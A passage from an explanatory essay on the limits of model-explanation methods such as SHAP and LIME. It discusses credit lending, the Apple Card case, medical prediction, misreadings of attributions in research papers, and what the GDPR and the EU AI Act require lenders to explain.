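The same project tested whether explanations help lenders make their models fairer. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that two of the proposals they received were to drop the features that the tools had identified as driving the gap between groups. This made the models significantly less accurate without making them significantly fairer. Automated searches worked much better, including one that trained the model for both high accuracy and a small gap.

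Two proposals aren't many, but one would expect this result if the remaining features carry much of the same information, as marital status did for sex in Begley and colleagues' income model.

### Apple Card and the Bank of England test

In 2019, customers complained that Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower limits than men with similar finances. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, uses the case as an example of an outcome that attributions struggle to explain, because gender was not an input.

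The complaint is well documented, but New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Some couples who shared their finances had different individual credit histories, which many of them had not expected to matter. The case shows that people lose trust in decisions that nobody explains to them, but it isn't evidence that an attribution method missed a bias.

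Cickovic and Serafino's own evidence comes from a simulation. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the resulting rankings with the true weights. They repeated all this 500 times.

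With independent features, every method recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. With correlated features, the typical rank correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some were negative. For a ranking of ten features, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{10\,(10^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of places by which each feature is off. A value of 0.5 means that $\sum d^2 = 82.5$, so features are typically about three places from where they belong. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten.

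The experiment compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, although the post treats the errors as failures to describe the model. A ranking could differ from those weights because the method described the model badly. The model may also have learned to use a feature correlated with the one that generated the data, in which case a method that reports the correlated feature is correct. Because the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, it is better evidence against reading attributions as facts about borrowers than against using them to audit a program.

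Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance for groups of features, which is consistent with FinRegLab's results. They also recommend testing how a model's outputs change when its inputs change. They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP impractical for routine use.

### Medicine: describing a model and explaining a disease

When a cardiologist uses a prediction model and tells a patient that his risk of heart disease is high, the patient will probably want to know why and what he can do about it. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that these are causal questions, which explanations of ordinary prediction models can't answer.

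Their argument uses the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between three aims. Description summarises patterns in data, prediction estimates outcomes for new cases, and explanation identifies causes. A prediction model learns whichever associations reduce its errors, so an account of how it works can at best describe the patterns in its training data. Explainable AI produces such accounts, so it belongs under description rather than explanation.

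They illustrate this with simulated hospital patients, some of whom have kidney disease. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew every cause. They trained boosted decision trees on 20,000 patients to predict the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model was reasonably good. Given one new patient with the disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease about 80% of the time. They then computed SHAP values.

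| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk by raising blood pressure | Least important feature | The model already has blood pressure |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients get lower predictions | The data include only hospital patients |
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important feature, raises predictions | Diabetes, which the data omit, leads to both |

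The age result is the least intuitive. Suppose there are 10,000 young and 10,000 old people, and hospitals admit half of those with kidney disease. Hospitals also admit 2% of the young people and 30% of the old people without kidney disease, for other reasons.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| In hospital with kidney disease | 100 | 300 |
| In hospital without it | 196 | 2,820 |
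| Share of hospital patients with the disease | 34% | 10% |

Old people are three times as likely as young people to have kidney disease, but among hospital patients, the old are much less likely to have it than the young. A model used in that hospital should therefore predict a lower risk for older patients, and an explanation of the model should show this. That does not mean ageing protects the kidneys. Acting on the insulin result would be worse, because patients who stopped taking insulin would probably become more ill and would be no safer from kidney disease.

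Carriero and colleagues also conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model makes sense, because a good model can use a feature in the "wrong" direction. In the pneumonia example, though, a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had good reason to worry. Both points can hold if a surprising direction is a reason to investigate the model rather than reject it. Whether the pattern is harmful then depends on how the model is used. The age pattern is harmless if doctors use the model to diagnose similar hospital patients, but relying on a model with the asthma pattern to decide who gets treatment is dangerous.

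Readable models have the same limitation. Researchers who fit a regression can usually justify a causal reading for at most one of its variables, such as a treatment.

The simulation shows that such reversals can happen in an accurate model, but not how common they are in real ones. The claim that patients and doctors want causal answers is also an argument from the nature of medical decisions rather than the result of a survey. It is a plausible one, though, as advice on what to change is useless without a causal claim behind it. (Doctors who want to know whether a model is biased need a different kind of help, and explanations did little for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.)

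The paper still allows for several more modest uses of explanations, including auditing, exploring data and suggesting hypotheses. A hospital might use SHAP to find that a model's predictions depend mostly on insulin, and then ask whether someone forgot to record diabetes.

### Research papers that read explanations as findings

Researchers' misreadings are easier to document than patients' because they appear in published papers. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. In 42% of these, the conclusions were about the data instead of the model. For example, one paper claimed to have found what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and another recommended a model combined with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

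The 42% figure depends on how one reads phrases such as "has a positive impact on", which some researchers may have used loosely. But 109 of the 150 papers appeared in leading journals, so the practice isn't confined to inexperienced authors.

Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions would be right. They simulated data in which they knew each feature's marginal effect, the change in the outcome that goes with a change in the feature. They checked whether the explanations got the signs of these effects right, ranked the features correctly and found the most important ones. The explanations typically didn't, even when the true relationship was a weighted sum, the features were independent and the model predicted well. Results got worse as the number of features grew.

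A SHAP value can have the opposite sign to the feature's effect because, in a weighted sum of independent features, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For example, if each extra point for cleanliness raises a hotel guest's satisfaction by 2 and the average cleanliness rating is 4, a guest who gives 3 gets a SHAP value of $-2$, and one who gives 5 gets $+2$. A researcher who takes the $-2$ to mean that cleanliness lowers satisfaction gets the direction of the effect wrong. If ratings are symmetrical around the average, the SHAP value and the effect will have opposite signs for half of the guests whose rating isn't exactly average.

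The error comes from reading single SHAP values as effects. A careful researcher would avoid it by plotting the values of many guests against their ratings, which in this example would give a straight line with a slope of 2. Ragodos and colleagues recommend another correction, dividing each value by the rating's distance from the average. They also found that averaging explanations over several accurate models showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME didn't help. No remedy solved the problem completely, and they conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses and never to confirm them.

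Even a perfect correction would recover only an association. For example, guests who find a hotel clean may also have paid for better rooms. To infer a cause from an explanation, a researcher has to show that the explanation fits the model, the model fits the data, and the association in the data is causal. Ragodos and colleagues tested the first two together, but the third needs separate evidence.

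*Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu et al., 2021) shows a different version of the problem in medicine. To find which entry rules for lung cancer trials could be relaxed, Liu and colleagues re-created past trials from patient records. They calculated the hazard ratio, which compares death rates under two treatments, for different combinations of rules. They then used Shapley values to divide the effect among the rules, and took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect.

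A Shapley value is an average, so it can be zero when effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose there are two rules, one about blood tests and one about age.

| Rules in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Blood tests only | 0.74 |
| Age only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.86 |

The blood-test rule lowers the ratio by 0.06 if there is no age rule and raises it by 0.06 if there is one. Its Shapley value is $\tfrac12(-0.06)+\tfrac12(0.06)=0$, yet dropping it would change the ratio with or without the age rule.

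Besides calculating Shapley values, Liu and colleagues relaxed the rules and recalculated the hazard ratio for the larger group of patients. The number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the ratio fell by an average of 0.05. This result is much better evidence for relaxing the rules than the near-zero Shapley values are, because it tests the combination they propose. However, it still comes from records, not a randomised trial.

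Some of these misreadings would be easier to catch if papers described their attributions more fully. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that reports or relies on attributions. It asks researchers to state the assumptions behind an attribution, such as how they filled in absent features and what they compared the case with. Reviewers can then question those choices, though a checklist can't ensure that they are good ones. If the bank had followed such a checklist, its letter would have had to mention the reference person, and the applicant could have asked why that person earned £50,000 rather than £35,000. Sarpong and Commey also want readers to distinguish attributions from causal effects, which require assumptions about how the data came about that researchers seldom state.

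### What European law requires

In Europe's leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the firm had reached that assessment. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind.

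According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person affected to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

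This is a claim about the model, and it is more demanding than Regulation B's. The word "actually" excludes an account that is plausible but unfaithful, and "how" requires more than a list of factors. "Income was the main reason" would probably not meet this standard. The bank would do better to tell the applicant that she would have passed with £10,000 more income or £7,500 less debt, which it could do without claiming that either change would make her more likely to repay.

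The blog SmarterArticles doubts that the ruling achieves much, citing German research on how popular explanation methods can't establish whether a decision was wrong. That is true when a decision follows correctly from a bad model. But someone who learns which of her data a firm used can at least discover errors in them, which alone may be enough to overturn a refusal.

The EU's AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk, adds two further duties. Under Article 13, the company that supplies a system must make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly, and must provide instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and known risks. Accuracy depends partly on who actually repays, but it doesn't show what causes repayment.

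Article 86 gives the person affected the right to ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A lender could describe the system's role, for instance by stating that an employee relied on the score, without revealing how the score depends on income. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the most important inputs.

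These duties are not yet fully in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so its date is less certain, but it covers only high-risk systems and may be of little use to a refused applicant before December 2027.

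| Rule | What it requires | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The principal factors that the system scored | About the model, without direction or size |
| Colorado's law | The data that AI used, and a chance to correct them | Neither: it concerns the accuracy of the records |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Which personal data the company used, and how | About the model |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the lender interpret the output | About the model and its accuracy |
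| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | About the procedure, and possibly the model |

None of these rules requires a lender to explain what makes people repay. That may change in the United States, where FinRegLab reports a debate over whether refusal letters should include personal advice on how to get approved later. A lender could use its model to work out which inputs would have to change. To give good advice, it would also need to know whether the applicant can change them, how long that would take, and what else in her finances would change at the same time.
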